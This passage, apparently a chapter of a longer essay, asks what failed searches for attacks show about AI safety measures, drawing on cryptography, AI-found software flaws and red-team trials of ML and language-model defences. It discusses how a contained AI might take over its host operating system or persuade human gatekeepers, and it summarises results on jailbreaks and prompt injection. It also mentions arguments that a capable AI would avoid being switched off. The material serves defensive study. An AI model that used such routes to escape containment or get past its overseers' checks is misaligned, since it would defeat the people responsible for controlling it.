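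ARC now aims to analyse an AI's internal structure to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic. Testing is a poor way to estimate this when failures are rare. If an AI does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, describes a method that would give an estimate even if nobody had ever seen a failure. Someone who objects that a superintelligence would circumvent a safety measure could then offer a probability instead of an attack story.

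ARC is a long way from that. It can estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network with random settings more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the same account says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use that structure. ARC has also made little progress on detecting when an AI's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as video from a hacked camera does. The researcher writes that he can't begin to explain how such a detector would work, and ARC has mostly set the idea aside.

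The researchers also have a breaker's story against their own plan. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals only what it outputs for each input. If somebody scrambled an AI this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore proposes to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

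Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The plan depends on everything a computer program does having a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and on that explanation being not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, to which he gives less than even odds. He calls this a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

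He also states a bolder conjecture, that for every problem, estimates based on structure improve faster with extra computing than the best estimates based on trials. It has the form

∀p ∃e: e beats the best trial-based method on p

where p is a problem and e is a way of estimating the answer from structure. A mathematician could refute it by proving that some problem has no such e. If ARC merely fails to find one, Christiano can reply, like the critic whose attack story has just failed, that another might work.

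## Cryptography: security against attackers whose methods are unknown

In ARC's game, a training method is rejected once somebody thinks of a story in which it fails. Cryptographers, who design ciphers and digital signatures, found a way in the early 1980s to do part of their work without such stories. When a colleague proposes a cipher, they write an exact threat model that specifies what the attacker wants, what he can see and how much computing he can do, but leaves his method open. Then they try to prove that every attacker within those limits fails. They don't ask doubters how the cipher would fail, and they don't accept "someone smarter will break it" as an objection.

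### A guessing game

In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts them. To define what it means for such a scheme to be secure, cryptographers imagine a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The defender generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
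3. The defender tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Anyone can be right half the time by guessing at random. The *advantage* of an attacker A is the distance between his success rate and one half, when the keys are n bits long:

Adv_A(n) = |P(A guesses correctly) − ½|

An attacker who is right 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The scheme is secure if

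for every efficient attacker A, Adv_A(n) is negligible.

An attacker is *efficient* if the number of steps he takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every fixed power of n. The definition needs both limits because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key, and an attacker who makes only one guess could still be right by luck.

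*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) introduced the idea behind this game, though later cryptographers refined its rules. The attacker picks both messages himself, which should make his task easy. If he still can't tell their encryptions apart, he can't learn anything from the encryption of a message he has never seen.

The definition rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attacker has the public key, so he can encrypt both messages himself and see which result matches. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that RSA, a widely used public-key system, adds random values to short messages for this reason. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson added no random data when he posted a scrambled version of an unpublished paper's title in November 2026, so anyone could scramble a guess and compare it with his post. Somebody had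 recovered the title by the next morning, according to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

### A proof about every attacker

Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme that meets their standard. The recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product N, but not the primes. Suppose N is 21, which is far too small to be safe. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number that shares no factor with 21, squares it, divides by 21 and sends the remainder, which is always 1, 4 or 16. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by a published number, here 5, before taking the remainder, and gets 5, 17 or 20. The recipient knows that 3 is a factor of 21, so she divides the number she receives by 3. A remainder of 1 means 0, and a remainder of 2 means 1.

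When N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two groups of numbers apart without knowing the primes. Suppose an attacker wins the guessing game 60 per cent of the time. A mathematician could then give him any number from either group as an encrypted message, and his guess would identify its group with 60 per cent accuracy. So if no efficient method can separate the two groups, no efficient attacker can win the game.

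A mathematician can prove a scheme secure without knowing how an attacker would try to break it, so the proof covers even strategies nobody would recognise, including a superintelligence's. The computability theorem about containment doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns only one particular scheme.

The guarantee holds only if the two groups are hard to tell apart, and nobody has proved that they are. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers call such a claim a hardness assumption, and they believe it because capable people have spent years looking for an efficient method of telling the groups apart without finding one. The critic's claim that an attack exists therefore becomes a claim that such a method exists. This new claim concerns a short mathematical problem, and anyone who finds a method can demonstrate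 it by solving examples that other people set.

### Who has tried to break it

A designer's failure to break his own cipher is very weak evidence that it is secure. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, observed that anyone, no matter how unskilled, can design an algorithm that he himself cannot break. A later note, *Schneier's Law*, traces the idea to the mathematician Charles Babbage in 1864. Schneier also points out, in *Security in the Real World*, that watching a program encrypt a file and decrypt it again shows that it works, but not whether it is secure. Better evidence comes from other people's failed attempts to break the cipher, and its strength depends on who tried, for how long and with what tools. The record of such attempts is now long enough to judge how reliable this evidence is.

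RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt a message protected by a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 a team did it in about eight months, using some 1,600 computers belonging to about 600 volunteers. Computers had become faster and the internet had made it possible to combine them, but mathematicians had also found better ways to factor. Rivest's estimate had assumed the best method known in 1977. The definition of security leaves the attacker's method open, but anyone choosing a key length needs an estimate like Rivest's, and such estimates are based on known attacks.

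Users of RSA could respond to better attacks with longer keys, but users of SIKE could not. SIKE was a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Its central idea dated from 2011. In July 2022, the month NIST advanced SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that used a theorem from 1997 and recovered a secret key in about an hour on one processor core. That February, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that was a finalist in the same competition. His attack could recover a key of the smallest proposed size in a weekend on a laptop.

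Researchers have since begun using AI to search for attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, another signature candidate, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key at HAWK's smallest size from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Attacks on the larger sizes remain impractical. Doubling the key size would restore the old security margin but remove HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme the next day.

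In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. Researchers broke SIKE in much the same way.

NIST adopted AES, the cipher that protects most stored files and web traffic, in 2001. Green writes that it has withstood everything significant since then, including a lot of unpublished testing by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The best published attack on its full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key, so researchers practise on weakened versions. Mythos Preview made an attack on a version with seven of the ten rounds of scrambling 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack still requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's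 choosing.

| System | Scrutiny before the attack | Outcome | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 129 digits | 17 years | Fell in 1994 | Eight months on 1,600 computers |
| Rainbow, smallest size | 17 years | Fell in 2022 | A weekend on a laptop |
| SIKE | 11 years | Fell in 2022 | An hour on one core |
| HAWK | Two years of NIST review | Weakened in 2026 | 60 hours and $100,000 to discover |
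| AES, all rounds | 25 years as a standard | Still stands | No practical attack published |

How long a cryptographic problem has gone unbroken predicts little unless we also know how many people have tried to break it. Green thinks too few people have analysed the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even the old ones, to be sure that no good attacks remain. AES has had far more attention, and its designers could make it as messy as they liked, whereas a public-key system needs a neat mathematical structure that lets the key's owner reverse the scrambling. The selection process also deserves credit, because researchers found the attacks on Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK while all three were still candidates.

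In Anthropic's account of the AES work, the model first reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher told it that models tend to give up on problems they think impossible, and a few prompts and several days later it had found the new attack. The initial negative result therefore reflected the model's effort rather than the strength of AES.

### Where the proofs break

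Some schemes can be broken even though the mathematical problem they rely on remains hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents attack published constructions, eight of which failed at their stated parameters or claims. Each flaw was in what had been built on the hard problem. Usually the construction exposed a relation it was supposed to hide, or its analysis used a different probability distribution from the one it claimed. One commitment scheme, meant to work like a sealed envelope, could be opened to show any message. The agents found no attack on three other targets. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models, also uncovered what appears to be a previously unknown error in a published security proof.

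A correct proof can also leave out something an attacker can use, such as how long a computation takes. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys from several systems, including RSA, by timing them. To decrypt a message, a simple RSA program works through the secret key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. The time this multiplication takes depends on the message. An attacker who records the times for many messages can test a guess about one bit by checking whether the times vary as they would if the guess were right, then move on to the next bit, and so recover the key without factoring anything.

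Timing attacks don't contradict the security proofs, because the attacker in the guessing game gets a public key and an encrypted message but can't measure how long decryption takes. Programmers can disguise the message with a random number before decrypting it, so that the attacker no longer knows what he is timing. Cryptographers have also written new definitions in which the attacker learns something about the machine's internal workings. But someone first has to realize that information can leak through timing, or through radio waves from a computer's memory. With a proof, the designer doesn't have to predict what an attacker will do with the information he has, but still has to work out what information that might be.

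### Results without methods

In late November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some of the lattice problems (puzzles about repeating grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie NIST's post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). It therefore breaks nothing. But Anthropic said that the attack lowered the company's long-term confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure, while other papers released with it raised confidence in lattices without that structure.

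In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, more than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the work took the AI's failure to find better attacks on the mainstream unstructured systems, together with new theoretical results in those systems' favour, as meaningful evidence that the systems are secure. They also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort went into each. Outsiders need these details to judge how much evidence a failed search provides.

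Within a week, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed, without publishing their methods, that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some systems that protect the internet. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

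This resembles Yudkowsky's secrecy about the box games, except that the defenders can respond without the attack story, by moving to systems that rest on different mathematics. Someone who can completely break a cipher can also prove it without revealing how, by decrypting a message that a stranger has encrypted. A weakness that falls short of a practical break may not allow such a demonstration, and the companies don't offer one in their statement, so for now the public has to trust two companies and a government. The weeks of silence beforehand had led to a rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces the rumour through a blog comment and a post that Elon Musk amplified.

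### Could an AI safeguard have a proof like this?

A superintelligence has a limited amount of computing power. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try all the 128-bit keys for AES. However intelligent it is, a superintelligence has to find a better method than trying every key, steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. The engineer can therefore replace the vague phrase "sufficiently intelligent" with a number of operations, at least for the parts of his safety measure that use cryptography. For example, he could make the isolated computer's only exit open only for a digital signature made with a key stored elsewhere. An AI that can't forge the signature would then have to influence the people who hold the key.

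It is hard to see how a defender who relies on human gatekeepers could prove anything about them. He could define a game in which the AI talks to a gatekeeper for two hours and wins if the gatekeeper signs an approval. But he would then need a hard problem that any winning AI must have solved, and nobody knows of one. He also has no equivalent of a longer key. Adding one bit to an AES key doubles the work of trying every key while adding almost no work for the user.

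A committee looks like a substitute. If an AI could persuade each gatekeeper with probability 0.6, and ten of them had to agree, the chance that it would persuade them all is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

provided that the ten decisions are independent. They probably wouldn't be, because an argument that works on one person may work on his colleagues, and the first person persuaded may help to persuade the rest. If the decisions rose and fell together completely, the chance would still be 0.6.

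Engineers have no exact definition of harm for a trained network comparable to cryptography's "the attacker guesses which message was encrypted". No known hardness assumption implies that a network trained to refuse dangerous requests will keep refusing them. The network's structure also comes from training, so developers don't get to choose one they can reason about, as cryptographers do.

### The security mindset and its critics

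Yudkowsky argued in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), that AI developers should at least think like security professionals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published the dialogue. Its expert, Coral, divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who worries that someone will steal a file of passwords might move it to a better-protected machine. The harder part is designing the system so that its safety depends on as few assumptions as possible. For this, the programmer would store only scrambled versions of the passwords, so that a thief would gain much less from the file.

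The engineer who answers the radio attack with a metal enclosure is an ordinary paranoid in this sense. Yudkowsky would advise the engineer to stop collecting attack stories and look for a short argument that the measure works, with assumptions that other people can challenge. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral worries most about systems so new that their builders must invent their own best practices. Some readers doubted that security mindset differs in kind from ordinary paranoia, and thought it was just more paranoia.

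Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he asks why intuitions from that field should predict which approaches to AI alignment will work, when most fields are nothing like it. He thinks machine learning is its own kind of thing. For example, researchers can often swap two neighbouring layers of a trained network with little loss of performance, but nobody could swap a computer's processor with its hard drive. He also suggests that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, and imagines a parenting book about provably ensuring that they have exactly the goals their parents intend.

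Defenders of the mindset reply that machine learning can be unlike ordinary software without being any easier to secure. People began tricking chatbots into breaking their rules as soon as companies released them. The defenders add that the mindset rests on two separate arguments, not on an analogy. The first is that a capable AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The second is that a powerful search for ways to satisfy an instruction will find ways its author didn't want. If those arguments are right, developers face an intelligent adversary however the AI works internally.

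Pope's objection is strongest when the mindset is applied to training methods. A developer who trains an AI to share human goals is trying to avoid creating an adversary, and whether he will succeed is a question about machine learning on which the history of ciphers has little bearing. The objection is much weaker when the measure is an isolated computer or a filter, because the engineer builds those for the case in which training has failed or a user means harm. He has already assumed an attacker, so we can ask him what that attacker knows, what it can do and how much computing power it has.

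## Old software flaws found by a stronger searcher

Most programs have no proof of security. People trust them because programmers have spent years reading the code, attacking it with automated tools and fixing the flaws they found. An engineer who relies on that record reasons that many capable people have looked for flaws, so few serious ones can remain. The critic answers with the imagination rejoinder, that a smarter searcher might still find plenty. Usually nobody can tell who is right, because that would take a better searcher than any the engineer has already used, but in 2026 Anthropic had one.

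In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using the model that also found the attack on HAWK to search widely used open-source programs for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use. They put each program in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Another copy then threw out reports that were correct but trivial.

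### What people had missed

The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, let strangers on the internet take complete control of certain servers.

A third flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. Researchers have tested FFmpeg heavily by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes, and some have written papers on how to fuzz such software. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 but was harmless until somebody reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues say every fuzzer and human reviewer has missed it since then. They don't consider it critical, because an attacker would find it hard to do much more than crash the program.

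The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. They spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg.

They also compared models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes important open-source software. They ran each model once from each of some 7,000 starting points and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, where the top step means an attacker controls what the program does next. The highest step that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, reached was the third, and it did so only once. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten fully patched programs. Opus's failure to take over those ten programs therefore did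 not prove that nobody could.

### How much outsiders have confirmed

In April outsiders could check very little of this. The programs' maintainers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, and Carlini and colleagues kept the rest secret to avoid helping attackers. For some of the secret flaws, they published a hash, a short string computed from a hidden file, which lets anyone confirm later that the file hasn't changed. A hash doesn't show what the file contains, and they admit the file could be empty. But they promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw, whereas Yudkowsky's secrecy about the box games has no end date.

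Their best independent evidence was 198 reports examined by security contractors, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and didn't know how often the model had flagged sound code.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 1,587 (91 per cent) to be real and 1,094 (62 per cent) to be of high or critical severity. The update also reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. However, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos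 found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the model's 23,019 candidates.

By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard for all its Claude models listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent, including flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and repaired 629 of the flaws. Anthropic considers the number of repairs a more reliable measure, though a slow one, because repairs take a long time to write.

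### A program that others had just searched

The model did much less well on curl, a data transfer tool that runs on phones, cars and servers. In May curl's lead developer, Stenberg, received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines of code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that his team spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing.

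But other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred repairs to curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg accepts that each round of repairs makes the next flaw harder to find. His result is good evidence that Mythos Preview added little to what those tools had done, but weaker evidence about how the model compares with human reviewers, who had missed the flaws the earlier tools found.

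It would also have been wrong to conclude that curl was now nearly free of flaws, and Stenberg warned at the time that more would turn up. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 22 flaws in a single October release. An Anthropic researcher had used the company's new scanning service to find one of them, which curl rated high severity, a rating it had given only two other flaws since 2021. That flaw and some of the other 21 may have entered the code after the May scan.

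In November the same service sent the project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted only five, but that another 36 were genuine bugs. So about 91 per cent of the reports identified a real problem, about the same share as the security firms had confirmed elsewhere. The disagreement was mostly about which bugs count as vulnerabilities. Even by the maintainers' stricter standard, curl had 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by then, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May.

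At least some of those flaws were in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. Stanislav Fort, of the rival firm AISLE, says his company later searched curl and found six vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had missed, including the oldest ever discovered in the program. He has a commercial interest in that comparison, but Stenberg confirms that AISLE has found more vulnerabilities in curl than anyone else. If Fort is right, the May scan found one of at least seven vulnerabilities in the code at the time.

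### What a failed search is worth

Suppose that searchers look for an attack on a safety measure and find none. If no attack exists, they were bound to fail. If one does exist, they would still have failed with probability 1 − s, where s is their search power. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an attack exists, after the search = odds before the search × (1 − s)

Someone who starts at even odds and learns that a search with a power of 0.9 has failed is left with odds of 0.1 to 1, a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If the power was only 0.2, the odds are 0.8 to 1 and the probability is 44 per cent.

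| Search power | Chance of an attack, starting from 50% | Chance of an attack, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% |

The right-hand column is closer to the truth for large programs. If curl, with its many audits, could have 81 vulnerabilities in a year, we should be almost sure that any program of similar size has at least one, and a search that finds none should hardly reassure us. But software has unusually many flaws, because it has so many parts and a mistake in one line can be enough, so a critic can't assume that every safety measure is like this. An engineer whose AI can only answer yes or no has far fewer things to get wrong. He may reasonably start nearer the middle column, where a good search that finds nothing should reassure him a great deal.

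It is harder to estimate s, the power of the search. People tend to cite effort instead, such as a program's years in use or the hours a red team has spent on an AI safeguard. More effort raises s only if the extra work could find something the earlier work could not. If ten independent searches, each with a power of 0.2, all find nothing, they multiply the odds that a flaw exists by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so together they are nearly as good as one search with a power of 0.9. But if all ten teams use the same tools and assumptions, the last nine add very little. Similarly, a fuzzer can run for years without finding a flaw that random files almost never trigger.

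Engineers can estimate search power by planting flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the searchers find. They can also wait, as the curl developers have done, to see which existing flaws turn up later. Neither method covers attacks that nobody ever recognises. Engineers can't plant flaws they can't think of, so their estimate may be accurate for familiar kinds of attack and far too high for others.

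### Attacks that people could not find

The critic is worried about those other attacks, and we can give them a probability of their own. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a measure has a weakness that people could find, and a 0.3 chance that it has one that only a stronger attacker could find. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one exists is

1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58

Capable people now search and find nothing. Their search had a power of 0.95 against the kind that people could find and none at all against the other kind. The odds of a weakness that people could find fall from 0.4/0.6 to a twentieth of that, which is a probability of about 0.03. The chance of the other kind stays at 0.3, so the chance that some weakness exists is now

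1 − (0.97 × 0.7) ≈ 0.32

The imagination rejoinder is right that people could go on searching for a century without getting the risk below 0.3. But it is wrong that their failure to find a weakness is no evidence, since that failure lowered the original risk estimate by nearly half. The engineer overstates the evidence if he quotes 0.95 as the power of the whole search. Against weaknesses of either kind, the search had a power of only 0.95 × 0.4/0.58, or about 0.66.

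This calculation assumed that the two kinds of weakness are independent. A careless builder would probably leave both kinds, in which case a failed human search is also evidence that the builder was careful and that the harder kind is absent. The relation could also go the other way, since a builder might block every familiar attack by adding complicated machinery with obscure flaws of its own.

In the next table, the starting chances are still 0.4 for the easier kind and 0.3 for the harder kind. In the second row, the harder kind has a probability of 0.6 if the easier kind exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. In the third row, those probabilities are 0.15 and 0.4.

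| Relation between the two kinds | Some weakness, before the search | Some weakness, after it fails | The harder kind, after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Tend to occur together | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| One tends to replace the other | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

So the critic and the engineer can agree on how well people searched and still draw different conclusions, because they may disagree about how weaknesses arise. If the engineer relies on the second row, he should explain why the care that keeps out ordinary attacks would also keep out extraordinary ones. A critic who says we learned nothing about a superintelligence from the search is assuming the first row, and she should justify that assumption too.

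People understood the 27-year-old flaw easily once they saw it, so it isn't an example of the harder kind, even though they had failed to find it for so long. Carlini and colleagues write that the model relied on well-understood techniques, and Stenberg had not seen any AI report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of familiar ones. People could have found these flaws, and the researchers blame the failure partly on the habit of skipping a file because "obviously someone would have checked that before".

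The findings therefore mainly show that human searchers had less power than people assumed, even against attacks of the human kind. If the power in the example had been 0.5 instead of 0.95, the failed search would have lowered the chance of a weakness only from 0.58 to about 0.48. This helps the critic, though not in the way the rejoinder suggests. She can say that the engineer's experts missed weaknesses they were able to find, without having to mention any beyond their abilities.

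The tests give her little support for attacks that nobody would understand, which Arbital calls strong uncontainability. Such an attack could have shown up, because the researchers could check whether it worked without following every step. They discuss two long exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and say they are very confident that the programs work but less confident that they have understood them correctly. Still, they were able to describe both step by step. But Mythos Preview is far from a superintelligence, so its reliance on familiar methods is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence would use.

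### From a flaw to an escape

An attacker who finds a flaw may still have to get through several other defences. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a successful attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. The model also found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' software separate on shared machines, but could not produce a working attack there either.

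It did better when it started inside the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it began with an ordinary user's permissions and combined two to four flaws to gain complete control of a Linux system. This result is more relevant to the engineer, because an AI on an isolated computer also starts inside. He should assume that such an AI may be able to take over the operating system, and should not rely much on the system's permissions to stop it. But even with complete control of the computer, the AI would still have no network card and would not have persuaded the gatekeeper.

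The researchers distinguish between defences that make an attack impossible and those that only make it tedious. Tedious steps deter human attackers, who have limited time, but a model run at large scale gets through them quickly. An engineer who counts layers of defence without checking which type each one is will overestimate how well they protect the system.

The Linux defences may not hold against later models either. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Both models attacked a test version of the browser without its sandbox, the layer meant to contain an attacker who has exploited such a flaw.

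## Machine-learning defences and red-team trials

Researchers who propose a defence for a machine-learning system usually publish it along with the attacks it survived. Several times, other researchers have tried to break a whole batch of these defences. Their results show fairly directly how well "we tried and could not break it" has predicted whether a defence would survive attacks by others.

### Defences for image classifiers

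An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture. An attacker can often make it give the wrong answer by changing the picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. Defences against such pictures tend to have an exact threat model. If y is the correct label for a picture x, a perfect defence would ensure that the classifier f satisfies

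f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures how much the attacker has changed the picture and ε is the most he may change it. In the *white-box* version, he also knows everything about the classifier and its defence. Nobody can check every x′, so authors run attack programs and report how many pictures the classifier still gets right.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine white-box defences without mathematical proofs that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. They broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on an attacker set out in each defence's own paper. Under attack, the six classified between 0 and 9 per cent of pictures correctly, and the seventh classified 55 per cent correctly.

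The usual attack programs follow clues about which small changes to a picture will bring the classifier closer to a mistake. All seven defences hid these clues without removing the mistakes, which is why their developers' own searches had failed. One of the other two defences, adversarial training, shows the classifier altered pictures while it is learning. A classifier trained this way still got 47 per cent of attacked pictures right, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the claims made for the defence.

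Researchers responded by testing their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for the particular defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke them all. Most of the defences added no protection. The attackers notified the researchers behind every defence, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

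Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They found that authors had often tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Like the people who overlooked old software flaws, these authors missed attacks they could have found.

We should also expect published defences to have passed their authors' tests, because authors rarely publish a defence they have broken themselves. Passing those tests therefore distinguishes a published defence only from those its author discarded.

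### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of language models face two related problems. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to give help that its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, and the model obeys the outsider instead of its user.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt or train the model on known attacks. Others use a separate filter or a hidden test. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For each defence, the team picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it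 plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. One filter did better, but still let 71 per cent through.

Researchers had often tested their defences using fixed collections of old attacks, but such tests can be very misleading. In one standard test on the model GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the stock attack never worked, while an adaptive search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases.

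Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person beat each challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people beat all 29 and the search beat 69 per cent, with up to 800 tries at each. But the human figure counts a scenario as beaten if anyone in the competition beat it. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them beat 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

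On some challenges, fewer than one submission in 200 succeeded. Such a defence looks strong to anyone who tries it a few times, but if each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

### Attacking your own defence

Researchers in this field now expect authors to state a threat model and attack their own defence as hard as they can before publishing it. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines from Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention.

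A written threat model settles in advance questions the engineer might otherwise argue about, such as whether anyone is allowed to bring a phone into the next room. Athalye and colleagues point out that it is often easy to break a defence by exceeding its stated limits, so they stayed within those limits, and the defenders couldn't complain that the attack was unfair. Under the second half of the norm, the engineer must look for attack stories himself, and report what he tried, before he asks the critic for one.

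Nasr and colleagues think that people who build defences for language models have largely forgotten these lessons, and that their testing is worse than testing of image classifiers was a decade earlier. They advise authors to spend some time attacking their defence by hand, since its designer is often best placed to find its weaknesses, and to make it easy for strangers to try too. They also warn that surviving the attacks in their paper is not a sufficient test, and that the most a good evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

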